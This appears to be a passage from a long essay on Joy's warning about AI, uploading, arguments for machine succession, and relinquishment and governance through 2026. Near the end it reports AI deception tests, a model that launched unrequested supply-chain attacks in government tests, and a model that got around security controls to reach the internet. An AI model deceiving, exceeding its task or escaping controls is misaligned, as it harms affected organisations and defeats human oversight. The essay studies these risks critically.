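Joy asked how likely it was that people downloaded into their technology would "be ourselves or even human". He thought robotic existence would far more likely be unlike human life in any sense people understand, and that humanity might be lost in the process. In his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More complained that these remarks were frustratingly offhand.

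The complaint is fair, because Joy gives no argument for his claims and treats surviving and staying human as the same thing. A person could survive without staying human, much as a caterpillar survives as a butterfly, and a copy of someone who had died could be fully human without being that person. Whether losing one's humanity is bad depends on what is lost. Few people would miss back pain, but an uploaded parent who no longer cared about their children would have lost something important, even with every memory intact.

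### How far had implants and brain maps come by 2026?

Nobody was close to merging with a machine in Kurzweil's sense. By the end of 2023, fewer than 100 people had received brain implants that let them control a computer, nearly all of them in trials for people with severe paralysis. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a patient in January 2024 and reported 21 participants two years later. The device has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In the first patient, most of the threads that carry the electrodes slipped out of place within weeks, although engineers recovered much of the performance by changing the software.

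These implants can transform a paralysed person's life. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute by trying to talk while a computer decoded her brain activity, though about one word in four was wrong. The next year, a team at the University of California, Davis decoded up to 97.5 per cent of another patient's words correctly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so these devices were restoring part of an ability rather than adding a new one.

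Uploading would require a map of the brain, and probably much more than a map.

| Brain | Complete wiring map | Neurons | Brains needed to match the neurons in one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | 285 million |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 29 million |
| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | 618,000 |
| Mouse | None yet | About 70 million | About 1,200 |

Going from the worm to the adult fly took 38 years, so the number of neurons mapped doubled roughly every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would map a whole human brain early in the next century. They may do it much sooner, since AI now does most of the tracing of neurons through the images. But in 2024, mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger.

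The fly also had to die, because researchers cut its brain into about 7,000 slices and photographed them. Uploading a person this way would destroy their brain, so they would be relying on Parfit being right about replicas.

A wiring map also leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another and how this changes with experience, so it is not a working mind. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a simplified simulation and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But the roundworm's wiring had by then been known for almost forty years, and no simulation was known to reproduce everything the worm does.

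### Could people merge before machines overtook them?

On this evidence, independent machine intelligence will arrive before people can become machines. By 2026, AI systems could do many hours of skilled computer work, while brain implants were still helping people move a cursor.

Better electrodes might not close the gap. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's senses take in around a billion bits a second, but that their thoughts and actions proceed at only about 10. A skilled typist and a champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded both work at about this speed. If the limit lies in the brain, most of the capacity of a faster connection to a computer would go unused. Kurzweil could reply that the computer would eventually do the thinking, but that raises the question of how much of the person would be left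 in it.

Building a new mind is also easier than improving a human one. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that human failings come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. An engineer who builds a new mind can avoid those constraints. Shiller adds that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. He thinks this is a reason to prefer artificial creatures, but it also suggests that a company in a hurry would build an AI rather than improve humans.

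Independent AI might also arrive before uploading. A computer able to run a human mind could run other programs too, and people who understood brains well enough to copy one could probably use that knowledge to build something better. Uploading could still come first if governments limited independent AI while brain research continued, but it would then depend on those limits, so it couldn't replace them.

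### Would people who refused be safe?

Some people would refuse to merge with machines for religious reasons or because they agreed with Searle, and others could not afford the operation. Joy worried that if genetic engineering divided people into "separate and unequal" species, it would threaten the equality on which democracy rests. Merger would create a much bigger gap. If an uploaded lawyer could make a thousand copies of herself within hours, her unmodified colleagues would soon lose their jobs, and it is unclear how many votes she should have.

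Hanson explored such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected copies of the most productive uploads to compete until their wages fell almost to the cost of running them. As in his earlier model, unmodified humans would need property to live on. Those without it could be priced out of existence by uploads that might remember having been human.

Moravec feared people who converted themselves into machines more than he feared robot companies. Engineers could build obedience to the law into a robot, but a human who became an "extensible robot" would have no such restraint. With enormous power and little accountability, these converts might trample the planet, even by accident. If governments banned conversion, some people would do it secretly, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. To avoid both dangers, he would require converts to leave Earth. People on Earth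 could still improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits.

The rule would give people who stayed human some protection while they were strong enough to enforce it. But the need for such a rule implies that merger does not remove the threat to them. Converts would begin with some affection for their relatives, which a robot might lack, but also with human greed and cruelty. People with better technology have often displaced people with worse.

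### Moravec's children of the mind

Moravec's other answer was that independent machines would be family too. A description of his book *Robot*, reproduced on Slashdot, quotes him as saying that intelligent machines would grow from people, learn their skills and share their goals and values, and could therefore be seen as "children of our minds". People generally hope their children will do better than they did, so they should be pleased when the machines outdo them.

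Joy wrote that the robots would "in no sense be our children". He was thinking of people downloaded into machines, so he presumably thought that machines that had never been people had even less claim to be our children. He has a point, because parents and children usually live side by side for decades, and children rarely inherit by displacing their parents. A passage from *Mind Children* that opens The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which is displacement even if the machines are our offspring.

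The claim that machines would share human values is the weakest part of the argument. Moravec himself expected companies in space to rewrite the laws inside them once nobody on Earth was directing them. He also saw machines as humanity's heirs, yet in 1994 he wrote that people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. It seems wrong to keep machines as contented slaves if they are valuable enough to inherit the Earth, and they cannot be heirs if they are only tools.

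The philosopher John Messerly took the same side in his reply to Joy, *I'm glad the future doesn't need us* (Messerly, 2003). Joy had assumed that a future that did not need people would be a bad one. To be glad of such a future, one has to think that whatever is worth keeping about humanity can go on without human bodies, or that something better can take its place.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that people alive now have a reason to want artificial heirs, because much of what gives life meaning depends on a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after one's own death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had asked people to imagine that everyone would die thirty days after they did. Cancer research, or a campaign to protect a forest, would then seem rather pointless. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could keep such projects going,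 perhaps more reliably than biological children. But the successors would have to be human-like enough to care about these projects, unlike a machine that counted grains of sand.

### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller makes the most careful argument for succession. He wrote that there is "something selfish" about fearing for our species when machines become smarter than people, and that the decent thing may be to engineer our own extinction. His argument runs roughly as follows.

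1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and the decay that comes with age.
3. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
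4. The land, energy and effort that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
5. People should therefore let their species die out and leave its resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and spends more time on the third. Suppose people enrich themselves by heating the planet. Their choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. Those people cannot complain that another policy would have left them better off, because under it they would not have existed. Yet most of us think that heating the planet is wrong. Shiller concludes that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, it is hard to see why it would not be right to make a small sacrifice for a better one.

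Many people reject that last step because they think it is wrong to create miserable people but see no duty to create happy ones. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future as well as some good, so people who gave the good no weight could hardly approve of any large policy. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count enough to justify ending the species.

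Shiller then considers several defences of humanity. One is that a good life may need obstacles and failures. He agrees, but thinks it very unlikely that humans have exactly the right amount of misery, and points out that nobody teaches children to waste money so that being solvent later will mean more to them. Designers could give artificial creatures any imperfections that would improve their lives, including bad luck in love.

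One might object to replacing humanity because humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a few small communities of humans could preserve the species. He also notes that humanity has been terrible for natural diversity. In a footnote, he suggests that a stronger conclusion is about as plausible: people should replace all animal life on Earth to end the suffering of wild animals. Since the same reasoning leads to both conclusions, readers who find the second horrifying may want to re-examine the premises.

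Shiller imagines humanity shrinking over the generations, with the last people enjoying the company of their artificial successors. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would fall to fewer than 1,000 after 23 generations, or about 700 years.

Shiller's proposal would probably never end in extinction. Suppose 99 per cent of people stopped having children, but the other 1 per cent had three per couple and raised their children to do the same. Their population would grow from 80 million to 8 billion in about 340 years. Voluntary extinction would need nearly everyone to agree for centuries, so people and machines would probably end up living together unless somebody broke Shiller's rule against force.

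### Sutton's forecast and Faggella's test

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, thinks people will have little choice. He gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and set out his reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. Humanity has no single authority or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
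2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI systems or to people enhanced by AI. He regards this as a major step in the history of the universe, in which living things that copy themselves give way to designed things. He thinks people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

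The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. The most intelligent people do not run most countries, and a machine could be brilliant without owning anything or wanting to. If the forecast is right, though, it supports Joy's fear, because humanity's displacement would be no less frightening for being inevitable and part of a grand cosmic process.

Daniel Faggella, an American technology analyst, also expects humanity in its present form to be temporary, but he thinks only some successors would be acceptable. He wants a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec used in 1994. Faggella means a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks moral value lies in conscious experience and in the power of living things to keep developing new abilities. Neither has to be human, but a worthy successor would need both. He fears that companies racing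 one another will build something unworthy, and he has called for international coordination to prevent it. He may therefore agree more with Joy than with Sutton about what to do next.

### What if the heirs are empty, or want nothing we value?

Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* how succession could go completely wrong even if the machines flourished. Competition might replace conscious minds with more efficient processes that feel nothing. The result, which he called "a Disneyland without children", would be an extraordinarily complex economy with impressive technology and nobody to benefit from it.

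Shiller accepts that people can reasonably doubt whether artificial minds could be conscious, or whether we could ever be sure of it. He thinks sceptics should not rest their whole case on that doubt, since science might remove it. But until it does, replacing humans would be an enormous risk. Suppose a world of artificial creatures would be ten times as good as a human one if the creatures were conscious, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they would be. Replacing humans would be five times as good on average as keeping them, but it would have an even chance of destroying everything of value for ever. A cautious person would wait for better evidence, or keep plenty of humans in case the creatures were not conscious.

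Conscious machines might still care about nothing that people value. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out just one human value could ruin the future. A successor with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Shiller's second premise assumes that designers can prevent this sort of mistake, and Faggella's test is meant to catch it. Sutton could reply that we would appal our own ancestors. But a medieval bishop who disliked much about modern life would still recognise grief, friendship and hunger, which a machine need not share.

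People alive now also have moral claims, whatever the merits of their heirs. They have not agreed to give up their homes, plans and children, and the prospect of a good heir does not give anyone the right to kill them early. Shiller answers this objection by ruling out force. Successionists can also say that earlier generations never consented to being replaced by us. That is true, but most of them died of causes unrelated to their replacement, and the people who replaced them were usually those they had raised.

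Shiller suspects that much of the resistance comes from bias in favour of our own species, which he compares to favouring one's own race or sex. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He asked readers to imagine well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans, and thought a person who sided with the aliens would have missed something. People do not work out humanity's value on a cosmic scale before deciding whether to defend it. Williams seems right that loyalty can be reasonable without such a calculation. That loyalty permits people to refuse to die for conscious machines, though it would not excuse cruelty to them.

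Even if Shiller is right, his argument doesn't make anyone alive today safer. His principle applies only when the harm to the present generation is comparatively small. If machines killed everyone in the next decade, that generation would lose everything, and the machines might be neither happy nor conscious. Shiller's argument concerns an extinction that people choose and manage over many generations, whereas Joy feared one they would not choose.

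### Which beliefs divide the two sides?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where arguments about AI diverge. They first published the study in December 2025 and later extended it to cover guests on Lex Fridman's podcast up to March 2026. They used language models to break down what each guest said into chains of reasoning, pair optimists about human survival with pessimists, and look for the root of each disagreement, meaning a point the pair would still dispute if they settled everything else.

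About 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned what is good or bad. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and disagree only about whether it will happen. LeCun expects machines to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible.

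The pattern looks different on the narrower question of whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. Truong and colleagues found 20 optimistic chains of reasoning and 16 pessimistic ones. Five guests made the most common optimistic argument, that AI could deal with other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Six guests on the other side argued that machines would match human abilities, leave people with no necessary role and take over as the dominant species. So far the disagreement is about what will happen.

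Some optimists and pessimists made almost the same forecast. Four optimists said that machines can repair themselves and survive in space, so they could carry life from Earth and humanity's legacy to other planets even if biological humans died. Two pessimists also said that machines would outlast fragile humans, but thought this was bad. No experiment could settle that disagreement, because it is about whether a legacy counts as survival. Another optimist argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, since the machines would at least go on to do something interesting.

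These numbers are small, and podcast guests are not a random sample. The software may also have misread some of them, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the chains had no reservations about 196. The label "optimistic" can also mislead, since at least six of the 20 chains given that label allow for a future in which everyone on Earth is dead.

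## Could defences contain the danger, or must some machines not be built?

The most common optimistic argument on Fridman's podcast was that AI could protect people from other dangers. Joy had rejected the idea of fighting dangerous technology with more technology. He thought shields against robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines would come too late, and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

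### Joy's case against shields

Joy began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard some of the discussions. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of missiles, but he called a shield over the whole country nonsense. He suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same research would produce weapons far worse than missiles.

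Joy also considered Eric Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. He objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He wrote that shields against robots and engineered organisms would face similar difficulties, but he did not explain why. Some defences clearly don't have such difficulties. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, and the vaccine was always far less dangerous than the disease.

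### Have defences worked against computer viruses?

In his reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000) used computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves and involve no biology, and when they first appeared, many people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. Kurzweil argued that the defences had been largely effective. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers, but did not show how he reached that figure. He admitted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, because people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that killed people.

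Computer networks have survived another quarter of a century of attacks, which supports his view. But attackers sometimes find a flaw before the software company has fixed it, so the first victims are harmed before everyone else is protected. Fixing flaws after an attack works when victims can restore their files and carry on, but it would not work against a replicator whose first success killed everyone.

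Something like the autoimmune disease Joy feared has also happened. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from intruders, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Technicians were able to repair most of the machines within days, often by hand, because the security software was a simple program that did not block the repairs. This made the failure much milder than the one Joy imagined.

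AI may help attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that its unreleased models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major security standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It is better for a company to find such an algorithm before a criminal does, but replacing a standard takes years. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. We can't tell from that number how many flaws are left, and an intruder may need only one.

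### Is alignment a better defence?

A shield is meant to stop a dangerous machine from outside, whereas alignment is meant to produce a machine that doesn't need stopping. If alignment worked perfectly, Joy's objections would mostly no longer apply.

Researchers have made progress in training models not to act covertly, for example by lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had taught two models a set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. In tests designed to tempt the models, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent for one model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the other. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement.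 Nobody knew how much of the improvement would remain when the models thought they were unobserved.

A more worrying result came in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with the separate programs that block dangerous hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

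The figures count completed attacks, so Astra, the newer model, may have succeeded more often when it attempted one, without making more attempts. That would still be a problem, because a model that misbehaves as often as before will do more damage as it becomes more capable. The test also shows why companies use several defences at once, since the blocking programs might have stopped many of these attacks.

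Joy's claim about timing therefore looks stronger than his claim about side effects. Alignment research is much less dangerous than a swarm of microscopic defensive machines, but in 2026 it was not clearly keeping up with advances in AI.

### What the biological weapons ban achieved

Joy's model for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The United States acted alone and set no conditions. Joy explained that these weapons took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so developing them would put Americans in more danger. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the decision into an international ban.

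Joy left out that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors who could check the claim. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

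Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. However, hardly any such regime existed for biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which he also cites, is a better model because it has inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so the declared stockpiles did not account for all the chemical weapons that members had.

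The American decision to stop developing biological weapons made sense even if somebody cheated, as the Soviet Union did. If the United States had continued, the Soviet programme would still have existed, and there would have been more dangerous research for others to steal or copy. The United States also gave up fairly little, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and no company was making large profits from anthrax.

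People would lose far more by giving up advanced AI. Joy admitted that the commercial and military uses of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology are harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. He wrote that this makes it harder to verify that people have stopped forbidden work. Inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, and he expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy or trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even at great personal sacrifice.

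### How much would people have to give up?

The biological weapons ban allowed vaccine research to continue, which makes it closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to Joy's. Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level" and thought the dispute was about how specific the restrictions should be. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hopeless, because thousands of separate projects were making things smaller for different reasons. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

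Kurzweil preferred to forbid a few specific capabilities. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nobody should build a machine able to replicate itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine must get its instructions from a secure central computer before it can copy itself. In von Neumann's terms, the machines have a constructor but not their own description, so the operator can stop them from reproducing by ending the broadcast.

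This idea is attractive for robots too, because a robot factory that could not design or make its own chips would be useful to its owners but could not start an independent population. The rule would still fail if an intelligent machine stole the instructions or if somebody built a factory without the restriction, so Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

Joy wanted to limit technologies that were "too dangerous", but he never said exactly which ones qualified. His critics made their own assumptions and may have attacked a broader ban than he had in mind. Even so, his rule is inadequate because engineers cannot tell from it what they may not build.

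### Would a halt cost lives and reward cheats?

Max More read Joy as demanding a halt to all three technologies. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he called this unworkable and "ethically appalling". He saw practically no chance of six billion people agreeing to it, and pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. A partial halt, he argued, would leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop it faster so that they could defend themselves.

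The nuclear example is less discouraging than he suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Treaties and pressure probably slowed the spread a great deal, though they did not stop it.

More's argument about cheats also depends on what the cheat gets. A country that secretly builds a better bomb gains an advantage over its rivals, but a machine it can't control would be a disaster at home. Few countries would cheat to build such a machine if they knew they couldn't control it. Nobody knows this in advance, though, and the leaders most tempted to cheat may also be the most confident that they can keep control.

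The cost in lives is the harder objection to answer. More complained that Joy would abandon billions of people to diseases that technology might cure, and described ageing and death as the extinction of humanity "one by one". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this argument. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it immediately rather than never increases average life expectancy when:

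(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would still be 33 per cent.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when the machines may be safer, so Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97 per cent risk. His model assumes that everybody's chance of dying stays the same from year to year, at 2.5 per cent if they can expect to live another 40 years. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent today, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.7 per cent.

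But the simple model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of humanity because much of the population is young. At that death rate, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 9.3 per cent. Waiting a year or two is therefore easier to justify than the model implies, provided that researchers use the time well. For many cases, Bostrom himself advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

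Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may be the best choice for a patient who would otherwise die soon. But a heart patient can refuse surgery, whereas a few companies would be imposing this risk on 8 billion people, including healthy children. Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the launch went wrong. And medicine may not need superintelligence. A program that designs drugs but cannot run a company might save many of the same lives with much less danger. If so, narrow relinquishment would avoid most of the harm that troubles More.

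### Could protective technology come first?

Bostrom had earlier proposed a middle course in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them, which he called differential technological development. For example, laboratories should have vaccines and sensors before engineered diseases become easy to make, and defences against tiny replicators should be in place before many countries can build the replicators.

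This answers part of Joy's complaint that shields would come too late, since they only need to arrive before the threat does. But Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies worth accelerating. He reasoned that it could help defend people against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This advice does little to help someone who mainly fears superintelligent robots.

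It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Researchers developed the method of training language models on human judgements partly as a contribution to alignment. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT pleasant and helpful enough to attract many millions of users, and the resulting competition sped up the industry. Better security for the computers that hold powerful models, or better ways of reading a model's reasoning, seem more likely to be protective, but even these make it easier for a company to justify building the next model.

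### Do institutions already act as brakes?

Joy wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he missed the brakes because he looked only at the technology. Courts, regulators, professional bodies and protesters shape a technology while engineers are still developing it. Forecasts that ignore them tend to be badly wrong. In 1974, experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100.

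The threat of a lawsuit can be one of these brakes. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other people's grain. That gave other firms a good reason to be careful. But no firm could pay for destroying the biosphere, so, according to an argument Joy cites in a footnote, the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a firm take account of the full risk. Since nobody would survive to sue, governments would have to prevent the accident.

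Brown and Duguid also pointed out that a replicator depends on its environment, which people are good at changing. People washed their hands, built sewers and tracked infections long before they could cure most diseases. Early self-replicating robots would be fragile and would need carefully controlled conditions, which people could take away. Machines in 2026 likewise still depend on chip factories and power stations, although people who profit from the machines may not want to use that dependence against them.

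Social forecasts can go wrong too. In 2001 Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of biotechnology who had declared that engineered food was dead. Farmers grew engineered crops on about 44 million hectares in 2000, and that area more than quadrupled by 2019. Protest kept the crops out of most of Europe but did not stop them in the Americas. An institution that blocks a technology in one place may therefore only move it elsewhere.

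In their shorter reply, Brown and Duguid called predictions like Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because a society that hears about a danger can act to avert it. If they are right, some past predictions of doom may have failed because people listened, so their failure is a poor reason to ignore new ones. Brown and Duguid added in the longer version that averting the danger would require difficult collective decisions and probably new institutions.

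### What have companies and governments done?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that early signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

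This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, but narrower, because it would not restrict drug discovery or ordinary chatbots. It is temporary in principle, but it might last a very long time because AI researchers are far from agreeing on the risk of extinction.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to stop. Joy had hoped that scientists would refuse dangerous work, whereas these employees wanted a way to slow everyone at once.

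Two months later OpenAI did slow down alone, pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI later said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, Business Standard reported.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and that the commitments are voluntary. The commitments cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These could help a company notice a problem, but none of them limits what it may build.

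The strongest commitments so far came on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

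Anthropic also promised that after training a model that advanced the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable. This is a small example of Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment, since it temporarily gives up one dangerous use of a machine.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal the same day, to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence and require new safeguards before each threshold. They argued that even an obedient machine could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. Such limits would require a way to measure how far a machine exceeds human intelligence. But machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and people may be unable to mark a test hard enough to show how far ahead a machine is.

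These events show that companies can hold back for a few weeks, even when it sets them back. If rival models doubled in capability every four months, a six-week delay would leave a company about a fifth behind. That is a serious loss, but Anthropic could absorb it, having raised 81.3 billion dollars from investors earlier that month. No company has yet given up enough to lose its place permanently. In every case, the company meant to build the same kind of machine later, with better safeguards.

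Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. He proposed a federal law that would make companies assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the most dangerous ones. Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as employees. OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to hasty ones. Established companies may also benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow, but that would not make the rules wrong.

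### What could counting chips prove?

An American law would not bind China, so a lasting limit would need an agreement that each country could check. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, but advanced AI now needs both. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so hiding such a centre is much harder than hiding a laboratory that grows anthrax.

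Inspectors could record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says. If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, a country that had hidden 1,000 of the same chips would need about 25 years. A count that was 99 per cent complete could therefore give everyone else plenty of warning.

But this protection would weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had cut the computing needed for a language model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for four years, the 1,000 hidden chips could do the job in under four months. Governments would have to keep lowering the number of uncounted chips they permit, or restrict research into better methods as well, which would be a limit on knowledge, Joy's least popular idea.

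Many AI chips are also already untracked. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them to China the year before. Such a wide range shows that governments are far from having a reliable register.

Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they are being used for. A company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, which is the difficulty Joy foresaw with commercial technology. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check these records against the owner's account of the training. This might show that a country had kept within an agreed limit on size, but not that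 the model was safe or that nobody had copied it to another country.

Some states might refuse to take part. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if persuasion failed and the danger was extreme enough, other countries should be ready to use force. Using force against a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to a summary of his views, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see it in how existing machines behave. This is Brown and Duguid's argument about warnings applied to governments. The argument depends on progress staying gradual. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first company to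 manage it could be years ahead before anyone had negotiated a treaty. Registers, inspectors and tamper-resistant chips would also take years to set up, so governments that waited for unmistakable evidence might agree to stop but have no way to check that the others had.
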